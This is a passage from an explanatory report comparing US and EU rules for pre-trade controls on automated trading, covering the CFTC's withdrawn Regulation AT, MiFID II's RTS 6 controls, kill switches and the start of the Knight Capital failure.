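The SEC was more receptive to commenters who worried about duplicated checks. An order may pass through two or three brokers on its way to an exchange, and they feared that each would have to run the full set. The SEC explained that the duty falls only on the broker with market access. It also made an exception for brokers that exchanges use to forward orders to another market with a better price. Those orders have just passed a full set of checks, so the forwarding broker needs to screen them only for mistakes.

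### Why futures have different rules

The Market Access Rule applies to securities such as stocks, bonds and options on stocks. It doesn't apply to ordinary futures contracts, including the S&P 500 futures whose sale led to the 2010 flash crash. Another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees those contracts, and it spent most of a decade deciding what to do about automated trading.

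In 2013, after the flash crash and the Knight Capital failure, the CFTC asked the public what new controls futures markets needed. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which went much further than the SEC's rule. It would have required pre-trade controls at certain trading firms, at the brokers that handle futures orders, and at the exchanges. The trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC even if they traded only their own money. They would also have had to show the agency their source code on request, without the subpoena it would otherwise need.

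Most of the industry objected to the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) summarizes the complaints in 54 comment letters, including opposition to registration, access to source code and "one-sized fits all" rules. After a public meeting in June 2016, the CFTC received another 19 letters, all expressing concern. That November it offered a revised version with controls at the exchange and at either the trading firm or its broker. Commenters still called it too detailed, too expensive and likely to duplicate existing checks.

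In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, thought it was based on the wrong assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He considered the demand for source code its worst feature, and he argued that the proposal would have kept a list of controls drawn up in 2015 in place as technology changed. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, called access to source code a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

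Tarbert's argument about the frozen list is weaker than it sounds. The SEC required certain kinds of control without fixing their settings, and limits on order size and exposure don't go out of date quickly. The majority's label for its own approach, "principles-based", doesn't distinguish it from Regulation AT. Rostin Behnam pointed out in his dissent, published with the CFTC notice, that the agency had also called Regulation AT principles-based, and that some advocacy groups had found it too vague. Dan Berkovitz, who also dissented, granted that parts of Regulation AT may have been "a bridge too far" but thought its risk controls deserved another look.

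The SEC's rule raised no similar dispute over source code. A regulator that wants to know whether a program is safe may need to see its code, which trading firms guard as a trade secret, but it can check that somebody limits the program's orders by inspecting only the limits.

The CFTC proposed a replacement on the same day and adopted it that December by four votes to one, with Behnam dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) lays down three principles for futures exchanges, which had until July 2021 to comply fully:

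- An exchange must have rules for traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.
- It must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

An exchange can comply by adopting rules and controls that are "reasonably designed" for these purposes, the same standard the SEC applies to brokers. The principles put no direct duty on trading firms and don't distinguish between orders from programs and orders from people.

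Supporters and critics agreed that the principles would change little at first. The CFTC believed that exchanges were already addressing most, if not all, of the risks. Quintenz welcomed the proposal as a way to write existing practice into law, while Behnam asked whether it would do more than add a formality. Berkovitz supported the final version as an "incremental step" (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, 2020).

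Behnam cited an episode from the autumn of 2019 as an example of what the agency should prevent. The volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought a CFTC requirement for message limits could have prevented the episode. A supporter of self-regulation by exchanges could reply that the exchange solved the problem without such a requirement, though only after it had occurred.

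Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the principles were too imprecise to enforce and that exchanges' interests differ from the public's. After the final vote, it predicted that the next flash crash would draw attention to weaknesses the CFTC had knowingly left unaddressed, according to Markets Media's *FIA Praises CFTC for Electronic Trading and Bankruptcy Rules*.

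The CFTC replied that exchanges have good reason to protect their own markets and that it could enforce broad principles. In 2019, it had brought a case against the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees trades in options, for failing to meet similarly broad risk management requirements. That case shows that the agency can punish a firm for breaking a principle, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that exchanges can't tell in advance what the principle requires.

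The CFTC's principles also have a narrower aim than the Market Access Rule. They deal with events at one trader that significantly disrupt the exchange or other people's ability to trade. A program could lose all of its owner's money through small, orderly trades without causing such a disruption. In the stock market, the same program would still have to stay within its broker's exposure limit. In futures, separate CFTC rules provide that protection by requiring the brokers that guarantee customers' trades to screen orders against limits.

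## How do the European rules differ?

The Market Access Rule applies to brokers, so a trading firm that sends orders through a broker has no duties under it. European law puts duties on the trading firm as well. It also covers stocks and futures in one set of rules, while the United States divides them between the SEC and the CFTC.

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main securities markets law, sets the general duty. A firm that trades by algorithm must have "effective systems and risk controls suitable to the business it operates". Its systems must have enough capacity and appropriate limits, and they must not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. This standard is about as general as the SEC's requirement that controls be "reasonably designed".

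*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed requirements, which range from staff training to simulated cyber-attacks. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the *Algorithmic Trading* chapter of the British bank regulator's PRA Rulebook still follows the wording of Article 17.

ESMA explained how it reads these rules in its February 2026 briefing, which followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls. The briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in inspections, so a firm that departs from it will probably have to explain why.

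Under Article 17, a firm must also notify regulators that it trades by algorithm. Its home regulator may ask for a description of its strategies, limits and tests, and may request further information about its systems at any time. In the US, Regulation AT failed partly because of a proposal to give the CFTC easier access to source code. Article 17 doesn't mention source code, although "further information" may be broad enough to include it.

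### Algorithmic trading with a human in the loop

Most of RTS 6 applies only to algorithmic trading. MiFID II defines this as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention".

In ESMA's view, trading can be algorithmic even if a trader approves every order before it goes out. Suppose a program proposes to buy 40,000 shares at €25.10 and a trader clicks to confirm. This is algorithmic trading, because the program chose the price and the quantity. ESMA excludes an order from the definition only if a person determines all of its parameters.

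ESMA's reading fits the law's purpose, since a trader who confirms dozens of orders a minute can't examine each one. But it gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect. A firm whose traders study every order would have a fair argument against ESMA's reading, and a court could accept it.

ESMA has settled several other borderline cases of what counts as algorithmic trading. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) confirmed that software counts if it automatically manages an order after someone submits it. *Algorithmic trading* (2017) excludes software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided no algorithm then carries out the trade. *Algorithmic trading* (2016) excludes a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm that trades algorithmically. A router that only picks the exchange is exempt, but one that also sets an order's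 size or timing is not. Splitting a parent order into child orders counts too, so the rules cover the software a broker uses to execute a pension fund's order in pieces.

The US rule doesn't need this definition because it also covers typed orders. In Europe, an order that a person types and sends without an algorithm falls outside the pre-trade controls in RTS 6, even though these are the orders in which people make typing errors such as adding extra zeros. ESMA still expects firms to run basic price and size checks on these orders under their general duty to manage risk. The gap may also be small in practice, since ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception now.

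### The five controls in Article 15

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control:

- price collars, applied to single orders and over a period of time
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order, such as a number of shares
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a limit on repeated executions, which disables a strategy after a set number until a designated employee turns it back on

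ESMA expects a firm to have all five controls for every instrument it trades by algorithm. A firm may leave one out if it would serve no purpose, such as a volume limit for an instrument traded by value, or if another control already does the same job. It must explain the omission in its yearly self-assessment. It may not rely solely on the exchange's controls.

Duplicate orders appear only in the US rule, and message limits and repeated executions appear only in Article 15. A European firm would therefore have a compulsory limit on messages to guard against a loop like the one at Credit Suisse in 2007. A US broker would have to catch the loop with its test for duplicates or with price and size limits that apply over a short period.

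To limit total exposure, Article 15 also requires the firm to set market and credit risk limits that reflect its capital, strategy and experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm. The firm must block or cancel orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, it must apply these controls to individual clients, traders and desks as well as to the whole firm.

RTS 6 is detailed, but it doesn't specify a price band or a ceiling in euros. The maximum order value has to stop orders of "uncommonly large" value, and each firm decides what counts as uncommonly large for its own orders.

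### Why a block that a trader can override is not enough

Suppose a trader wants to sell €5 million of shares but types €50 million. A warning appears, and the trader, believing the order is correct, clicks "yes" to go ahead. This warning is a soft block, which holds an order until the trader confirms it. A hard block would have stopped the order whatever the trader clicked.

RTS 6 uses neither term. But Article 15 requires controls that block, cancel or prevent bad orders, and a warning that the trader can dismiss does none of these reliably. ESMA therefore says firms must have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower levels. With a soft block at €10 million and a hard block at €40 million, the trader in the example would not get the order through, but a mistaken order for €15 million would trigger only the warning.

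ESMA also wants to stop traders from getting around a hard block. The trader may not override it with a colleague's consent, or split the rejected €50 million order into five orders of €10 million. Dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again, which gives the trader a second chance to notice the extra zero. If someone keeps triggering soft blocks, the staff who monitor trading should get an alert.

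Some very large orders are genuine, and Article 15(6) lets a firm release a blocked order temporarily, for one specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorize it.

ESMA advises firms to write hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible, so that no larger order can be entered. It also considers it good practice to update controls during the day as the market changes. A firm can't easily do both with a single limit, but it could fix an outer limit in the code and adjust a tighter one within it.

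ESMA also goes beyond the wording of Article 15 by asking for limits on parent orders as well as child orders. The article requires value and volume limits to keep oversized orders from "entering the order book". A parent order never enters the book, so on a literal reading the limits would apply only to child orders. Suppose a client sends an order for €300 million instead of €30 million, and the software splits it into 600 child orders of €500,000. Each would pass a €1 million cap, and only a limit on the parent order would catch the mistake.

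### Testing before release and after changes

Unlike the Market Access Rule, which regulates the checks around a trading program, RTS 6 requires firms to test the program itself. Under Article 5, a firm must have an established method for testing an algorithm before releasing or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorize the release. The method must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. Testing can't guarantee that a complicated program has no unintended behavior, so in practice an inspector can only judge how thoroughly the firm tested it.

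The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems (Article 7). It must also check that the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with the market where it will trade (Article 6). Before release, the firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many securities it may trade and how many markets it may use (Article 8). The Commission wants these limits to be cautious and the early monitoring to be closer than usual. A firm might start a new algorithm with ten stocks on one exchange and add more if it works as intended.

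The firm must test the algorithm again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behavior, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Examples include a new way of splitting orders, a different data feed, a move into another market and a change to the limits. The firm must record what it changed, when, and who made and approved the change.

Changes that look unimportant on their own can also add up. If a firm raises an algorithm's usual order size by 5 percent a week, the size will more than double in 15 weeks. ESMA expects firms to watch for this kind of drift.

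Deciding what to test is also difficult, because the rules call for tests of each trading strategy but neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 defines the term. ESMA warns that a firm could treat its trading in many securities on many exchanges as one strategy, or claim to have thousands. Its briefing now describes a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making, and produces observable trading behavior.

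Article 10 requires firms to stress test their trading systems and controls once a year. The tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months. ESMA admits that simulating the whole life of a trade is harder than simulating a large number of messages, so it accepts a "reasonable level of assurance" for the trading volume test.

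Article 10's fixed multiple of two is easy to check but arbitrary. If the previous six months were quiet, the test will be easy to pass. Volume can also much more than double, as in the Eurodollar episode of 2019, when the volume of data rose tenfold. Nor does Article 10 specify the period over which to count messages. A system might cope with 6 million messages spread over a day and fail when 100,000 arrive in one second. A sensible firm would test short bursts too, since overloaded systems can delay the data that an exposure check needs.

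### Monitoring and the yearly self-assessment

Under Article 16 of RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the risk management function or another independent control team. The trader knows best how the algorithm should behave but may be reluctant to stop one that is making money. The control team must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department isn't suitable because its staff lack the power and tools to challenge a trader.

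The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of an event. If a program adds $1 million of exposure a second, as in the earlier example, it could add $5 million before the alert and more while staff decide what to do. Staff may then withdraw from the market or use the kill switch that Article 12 requires. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its emergency contact procedures.

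Each year, the firm must also assess its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes a report, the internal auditors, if the firm has any, check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any problems identified in the report. ESMA wants the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article in the assessment and state whether it complies with each.

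The American certificate, which the broker's chief executive signs, makes it clearer who is to blame. The European report gives an inspector more to check, but a firm could fill in an article-by-article form without thinking hard about its own risks.

### Bought and outsourced algorithms

Many firms buy their trading software or pay another company to run it. Article 4 of RTS 6 leaves the firm fully responsible in either case, and requires it to know enough about the product to comply with the rules. The vendor may not be supervised by any financial regulator. If a contract could transfer the legal duty, a firm could escape the rules by buying its algorithm from a company outside the EU. ESMA states that an EU firm remains solely responsible when it uses a non-EU provider's algorithm.

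A firm needs control over an algorithm to take responsibility for it, so ESMA thinks the contract with the vendor should give the firm access to the algorithm's test documents and performance data. The contract should also let the firm suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent and help set its limits. A vendor may sell the same product to many firms, and a default limit that suits a large bank could bankrupt a small trading firm.

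When a firm can't meet a requirement itself because a vendor operates the system, ESMA allows the firm to obtain a contractual promise that the system complies. The firm still answers to the regulator if the promise turns out to be false. This gives the firm a reason to ask questions before it buys, and to choose another vendor if it gets no answers, though it may seem harsh on a small firm that can't inspect a large vendor's code.

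The same principle applies when one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them. ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. If both firms use algorithms, both must comply. A firm may outsource its risk management, including to a sister company, but it must keep someone in-house who helps set the pre-trade controls from a risk perspective.

### Firms that give clients electronic access

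European law imposes separate duties on firms that offer direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders under the firm's trading code. Article 17(5) of MiFID II prohibits this access unless the firm has controls to prevent clients from exceeding preset trading and credit limits, monitor their trading, and assess their suitability.

Under Article 20 of RTS 6, clients' orders must always pass through pre-trade controls that the access provider sets. The provider may use a vendor's or an exchange's software, but only the provider may change the limits. This requirement is very close to the "direct and exclusive control" that the SEC requires of brokers. Clients with sponsored access send orders that bypass the provider's own systems, and their limits must be at least as strict as those for clients whose orders pass through those systems.

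If the client is itself an authorized investment firm, it must also run its own controls, so its orders go through two separate sets of checks. The provider may not count the client's checks toward the provider's own duty. If MiFID II doesn't apply to the client, ESMA holds the provider solely responsible for the client's compliance. The provider must therefore get whatever evidence of compliance it needs from a client that no European regulator supervises.

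Before granting access, the provider must look into the client's ownership, strategies, controls, past trading, expected order volume and ability to pay. It must reassess the client's systems and controls every year. If a client passes its access on to its own customers, the provider must be able to tell those customers' orders apart, although it doesn't have to know who the customers are. It can therefore cut off one faulty stream of orders without blocking the rest.

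### One limit under both systems

The maximum order value shows how the two approaches differ. The US rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), doesn't name this limit. It requires a broker to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", and the broker can measure size in shares, dollars or both.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the limit? | The broker with market access | The firm that trades by algorithm, and any firm that gives clients electronic access |
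| Who sets it? | The broker | The firm. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set it together |
| Who may change it? | Only the broker | The firm. ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to take part. For access clients, only the provider |
| How can a blocked order go ahead? | The rule prescribes no procedure | For one trade, after risk managers verify it and a designated person authorizes it |
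| What must the firm document? | Its controls, its procedures and its yearly review | Its yearly validation report. ESMA also expects the method and reasons behind the limit, with data |

Suppose a firm caps orders at 20 million dollars or euros, and a client has a genuine order for 25 million. In Europe, a risk manager checks the order and the designated person releases it, while the cap still applies to all other orders. In the US, the broker follows its own procedures. A careful broker would presumably record its reasons for allowing the order, as SEC staff expect when a broker raises a credit limit.

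If the order later turns out to be a mistake, a European inspector can ask who verified it and who signed, while an American inspector has to ask whether the broker's whole arrangement was reasonable. But several of the European entries in the table come from ESMA's guidance. Article 15 itself doesn't specify which departments choose the number or require them to write down their reasons.

### Detailed rules or a general standard?

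Under detailed rules, a firm knows which controls to build. A European firm knows it needs a message limit, whereas Deutsche Bank couldn't tell which narrower limits the SEC would expect. An inspector can also show that a required control is missing without first proving that its absence was unreasonable.

A common list helps software developers too. The FIX Trading Community maintains FIX, a standard format that trading firms use to exchange orders. Its *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet* has codes for price and value checks that cite the matching parts of Article 15, so firms and their vendors can describe the same control in the same way. A general requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" is much harder to turn into a code.

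But the detailed European list leaves gaps. It doesn't cover orders that people type and send by hand, and it covers parent orders only because ESMA interprets it broadly. The SEC can apply its general standard to a new kind of failure without rewriting the rule.

Technical rules are also hard for outsiders to scrutinize. When ESMA was drafting RTS 6, its advisory group of market stakeholders declined to give advice because the standards were so technical, according to the European Commission (2016). Small firms may also struggle with the cost of so many procedures. RTS 6 allows for this by tying several duties to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the business, but this leaves some of the uncertainty that detailed rules are supposed to remove.

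The detail of the European rules has not made firms behave alike. ESMA found in its 2024 review that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It then published a 19-page briefing to explain what the rules meant.

Detailed rules seem better suited to things that a firm either has or lacks, such as a separate test environment or an independent monitoring team. They are much less useful for setting numerical limits, which Europe leaves to firms, as the US does. A European firm that caps every order at €10 billion still has a maximum order value, so a regulator who objects must argue about what is "uncommonly large", much as the SEC would have to argue about what is "appropriate".

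## What can a kill switch stop, and who can use it?

A kill switch stops all orders from a program or firm, good and bad, while a price collar or size limit rejects only the bad ones. Firms keep the kill switch for emergencies, when a program is plainly misbehaving and nobody has time to find out why.

### Blocking, cancelling and disconnecting

A kill switch blocks new orders and cancels those already waiting in the market. The block should come first, because a program that is still running may replace its orders as fast as the switch cancels them. On CME's futures exchanges, the block takes less than a second, according to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, but the cancellations can take longer, and some of the waiting orders may trade in the meantime.

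Cutting the firm's connection to the exchange is a third step, but a poor substitute for the other two, because open orders sit on the exchange's computers and remain there when the connection is cut. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, if a firm's messages threaten the market and the firm doesn't promptly fix the problem, CME closes the ports through which the orders arrive and charges $1,000 for each affected session. Orders already in the market stay active unless the firm uses a separate service that cancels them. A trader who unplugs the network cable in a panic could therefore leave hundreds of orders in the market and lose the easiest way to cancel them.

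A kill switch can also miss some orders. CME's kill switch doesn't cancel the bulk quotes that market makers post, and it can't cancel anything while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. Nasdaq planned to offer a switch from March 2014 that, after 3:50 p.m., would not cancel orders for the closing auction, because Nasdaq's rules didn't allow anyone to cancel them that late. If a faulty program entered an order at 3:49 to sell 500,000 shares in the auction and the switch tripped at 3:51, the order would remain and the shares might sell at 4:00.

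### The positions left behind

A kill switch cannot undo trades, so the firm still holds any position the program has already built. Stopping the program partway may even leave the firm worse off than letting it finish.

Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares and is supposed to sell $10 million of stock index futures as a hedge, so that a fall in the market costs the firm little. Someone presses the kill switch after the program has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures. The firm now has $6 million of shares without a hedge, and a 3 percent fall in the market would cost it $180,000.

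FIA notes that a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk while blocking those that add to it. Telling them apart requires an accurate count of the firm's positions, and that count may be what has gone wrong. A futures exchange also can't see shares held elsewhere, so it would see the missing $6 million of futures sales as new risk. A firm is safer if a person can finish the hedge through a separate system the switch doesn't cover.

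### When a program goes silent

CME offers a separate service called cancel-on-disconnect. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains that CME expects at least one message from each connected system within an interval the client chooses. If none arrives, CME sends a test message. If the system stays silent for a second interval, CME closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second interval, a crashed program's orders would stay in the market for about a minute.

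The service leaves in place any order that the sender marked to stay open until cancelled or until a certain date. It also doesn't react to a normal logout, and it doesn't help against a runaway program because the program keeps sending messages.

FIA wants firms to be able to choose whether to use cancel-on-disconnect, because it can add to risk. If the connection had failed halfway through the hedge in the example, the service would have cancelled the remaining futures orders. But FIA also points out that after a major network failure, cancel-on-disconnect may be the only mechanical way to remove orders. Clients who trade through a broker's systems usually can't rely on it if they lose contact with the broker, and have to ask the broker to cancel their orders by hand.

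### Firm, broker and exchange

The trading firm knows its own algorithms best and can stop one of them on every market at once. A broker can stop a client that won't stop itself, but only for trades that pass through that broker. An exchange can stop the firm's trading when the firm's own systems are down, but only on its own market.

European law requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without those records, it could only stop everything. CQG's *Emergency Controls* shows how one software vendor responded to the European rules, with a page where users can cancel orders by customer, trader, security or algorithm.

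ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any group of them at once. A firm that has to telephone six trading desks would struggle to meet this requirement. The document also suggests gradual procedures to limit the disorder that a sudden withdrawal could cause. Article 21 of RTS 6 also requires brokers that give clients direct electronic access to be able to block or cancel those clients' orders automatically.

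Exchanges and other trading venues have their own duties under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, known as RTS 7. A venue must be able to cancel a member's open orders in three situations:

- the member asks because it can't delete them itself
- the order book contains duplicate orders sent in error
- the venue or a regulator has suspended the member

If a member sends strange orders that aren't duplicates and doesn't ask for help, the venue would presumably have to suspend the member before using the kill switch. RTS 7 lets the venue suspend members on its own initiative. The venue must also have a policy on its members' duty to operate their own kill switches.

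### How US exchanges came to offer kill switches

The Market Access Rule doesn't mention kill switches. The SEC discussed them at a roundtable on market technology in October 2012, two months after Knight Capital took 45 minutes to disconnect its faulty software. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, everyone on the relevant panel liked the idea, but they couldn't agree on a design.

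After a technical failure interrupted trading in Nasdaq-listed shares in August 2013, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, met the heads of the exchanges. The exchanges were to propose rule changes to introduce kill switches, according to the SEC's statement that day (SEC, 2013). One exchange group, BATS, already had a switch, Compliance Week reported. NYSE filed its proposal in December 2013, and Nasdaq filed its own in February 2014.

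The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2014) describes how Nasdaq's kill switch would work. A member set a daily limit on the value of its completed trades, and Nasdaq sent emails when the total reached 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of that limit. If the total exceeded the limit, Nasdaq blocked new orders and cancelled open ones. Before trading again, the member had to tell Nasdaq's staff why the switch had tripped and why it was safe to resume.

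This design ignores open orders until they trade, a weakness that the SEC had refused to accept in brokers' own exposure limits. The emails would also give staff little time to stop a fast program, as would the early alerts that the SEC suggests to brokers.

NYSE replaced its first tools in 2020. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend its Rules* (2020) separates automatic actions from the kill switch, which works only when someone activates it. When a firm exceeds its daily limit, NYSE automatically sends a warning, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels open ones, depending on which the firm chose. The firm can also let its clearing firm, which bears the risk of its trades, set limits and use the kill switch. If both set a limit, the stricter one applies.

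Authority over CME's kill switch depends most clearly on rank. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes separate blocks for a single connection, a trading firm, and everything a clearing firm guarantees. A trading firm can't lift a block imposed by its clearing firm or CME, a restriction FIA also recommends. But one administrator at a trading firm can lift a block that another has just imposed.

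Most of these tools are optional for members:

| Tool | What sets it off | Can a member do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq kill switch, as filed in 2014 | Completed trades exceed the member's own limit | Yes |
| NYSE automatic actions | Orders and trades exceed a limit set by the firm or its clearing firm | Yes |
| NYSE kill switch | An order from the firm, or from its clearing firm with prior consent | Yes |
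| CME kill switch | An order from the firm, its clearing firm or CME | It need not press the switch, but its clearing firm or CME still can |
| CME cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection | Yes, if its clearing firm has the service turned off |
| CME port closure | Disruptive messages that the firm doesn't promptly correct | No |

NYSE adds that its tools are not designed for compliance with the Market Access Rule, for which brokers remain responsible.

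### Halts and price bands

Whoever uses a kill switch has to know which participant is at fault. Price bands and trading halts don't require this because they apply to everyone. An exchange's price band rejects any order too far from the recent price, and a halt temporarily stops all trading in a product or in the whole market.

Some halts interrupt a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. If large stop orders sit at $49, $48 and $47, the sale at $49 may push the price to $48 and trigger the next. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) describes pauses that begin when an exchange detects such a cascade. It cites the 2010 flash crash as evidence that even a momentary pause can give buyers and sellers time to return.

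A kill switch would have been hard to use that day because an exchange official would have had to decide within minutes that a lawful sale was the problem.

Halts also stop firms that have done nothing wrong from making trades they need to reduce their risk. FIA therefore wants exchanges to keep markets open as much as possible, and to use price bands and size limits so that one bad order doesn't pause trading for everyone. RTS 7 requires European venues to have pre-trade controls, mechanisms to manage volatility, and the power to cancel one member's orders.

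### When to press it

The main worry at the SEC's roundtable was that a kill switch would trigger at the wrong time. Panelists wanted several thresholds, and time for a firm to explain itself before the switch stopped its trading. An unusually busy day can look like a fault. If an exchange wrongly stops a market maker, the market maker's offers disappear, other traders get worse prices, and the firm can't adjust its positions.

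NYSE's rules show how this worry can weaken the control. NYSE appoints market makers to run the opening and closing auctions in particular stocks. If one of these firms trips an automatic block, it can't include its own orders in those auctions until NYSE reinstates it. NYSE expects these firms to set their limits high enough to avoid a block, and to get reinstated quickly if one happens. That protects the auctions, but it leaves looser limits on firms whose errors could do a lot of harm.

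Whoever presses the switch may also be held responsible for the losses. An employee who stops a profitable desk by mistake will probably be blamed, while one who waits can say he or she was still investigating. Exchanges limit their own liability. NYSE acts on a clearing firm's instructions only if the trading firm has consented in advance, and CME offers its risk tools only on a "best-efforts basis". Brokers can similarly protect themselves by agreeing the conditions with clients beforehand, and FIA recommends that they communicate those conditions clearly.

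The reply to all this is that waiting can cost far more. With the runaway program in the earlier example, a five-minute telephone call would add $300 million of exposure. Suppose that a false alarm costs a firm $200,000 in lost business, and that a real fault costs it $50 million unless someone stops the program at once. If *p* is the share of alarms that are real, an immediate stop is cheaper on average when:

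$$p \times \$50 \text{ million} > (1 - p) \times \$0.2 \text{ million}$$

This holds if more than about one alarm in 250 is real. The case for an instant stop looks strong for most firms, but it is weaker for a large market maker in a falling market, because the calculation leaves out the harm to other traders when liquidity disappears.

It is less clear that a computer should make the decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), Lou Steinberg of the brokerage TD Ameritrade told the roundtable that automatic switches "carry more potential harm than manual ones" because they can malfunction like any other software. Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, argued in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* that people can't monitor such complex systems and that computers must do it. Lauer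 has the better argument about speed. One compromise is to block new orders automatically, as NYSE allows, and let a person decide whether to cancel the open ones, some of which may be hedges.

The switch should also be independent of the software it has to stop. At the roundtable, Jamil Nazrali of the investment firm Citadel proposed that a firm have a separate connection for cancelling its orders. According to FinanceFeeds' *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection*, the options exchange Nasdaq ISE later planned a second switch, which doesn't rely on the member's own systems.

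Outsiders can't easily tell how often firms use their switches, or how often the switches fail. Article 12 doesn't require a firm to publish such events, and Nasdaq's rule required an explanation only to Nasdaq. RTS 7 requires venues to publish their policies, but not a record of each use.

A firm needs a kill switch most when pre-trade controls have failed. FIA suggests that the switch may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls, which may be true while those controls work. ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after any change to the switch's logic.

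## What went wrong at Knight Capital?

Knight Capital, a brokerage in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On the morning of 1 August, one of its order routers bought and sold billions of dollars of stock that nobody had asked for. The fullest public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them, but the firm also said at the time that newly installed trading software was the cause.

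### An old function left in the router

The router, called SMARS, took parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into child orders for the market. It once had a function called Power Peg. While Power Peg processed a parent order, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not test Power Peg after the move, so it did not discover that Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

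Then the New York Stock Exchange created the Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading small investors' orders. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012, and it was due to start on 1 August, which left brokers four weeks to finish their software. They had many other changes to keep up with. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules so far that year, most of them minor.

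Knight wrote new code for SMARS and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. An order flagged "yes" would go to the retail program if the new software received it, but would start Power Peg if the old software did.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. If the programmers had chosen a new flag, the old software would presumably not have recognized it, and the missed server might have caused only some failed orders.

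### Forty-five minutes

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS began handling some early orders for the retail program and one of Knight's internal systems started e-mailing a group of employees about an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of these e-mails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

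The SEC called the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the problem in time. John Allspaw, a software engineer, thought such signs look obvious only to people who already know what happened. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he asked whether the recipients had seen these messages before and had any reason to trust them. This is a good defense of the employees but a weaker one of the firm, which had let errors from a live order router arrive as ordinary e-mail.

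When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, a working router would stop after buying 500, but Power Peg no longer counted the shares it had bought, so it kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

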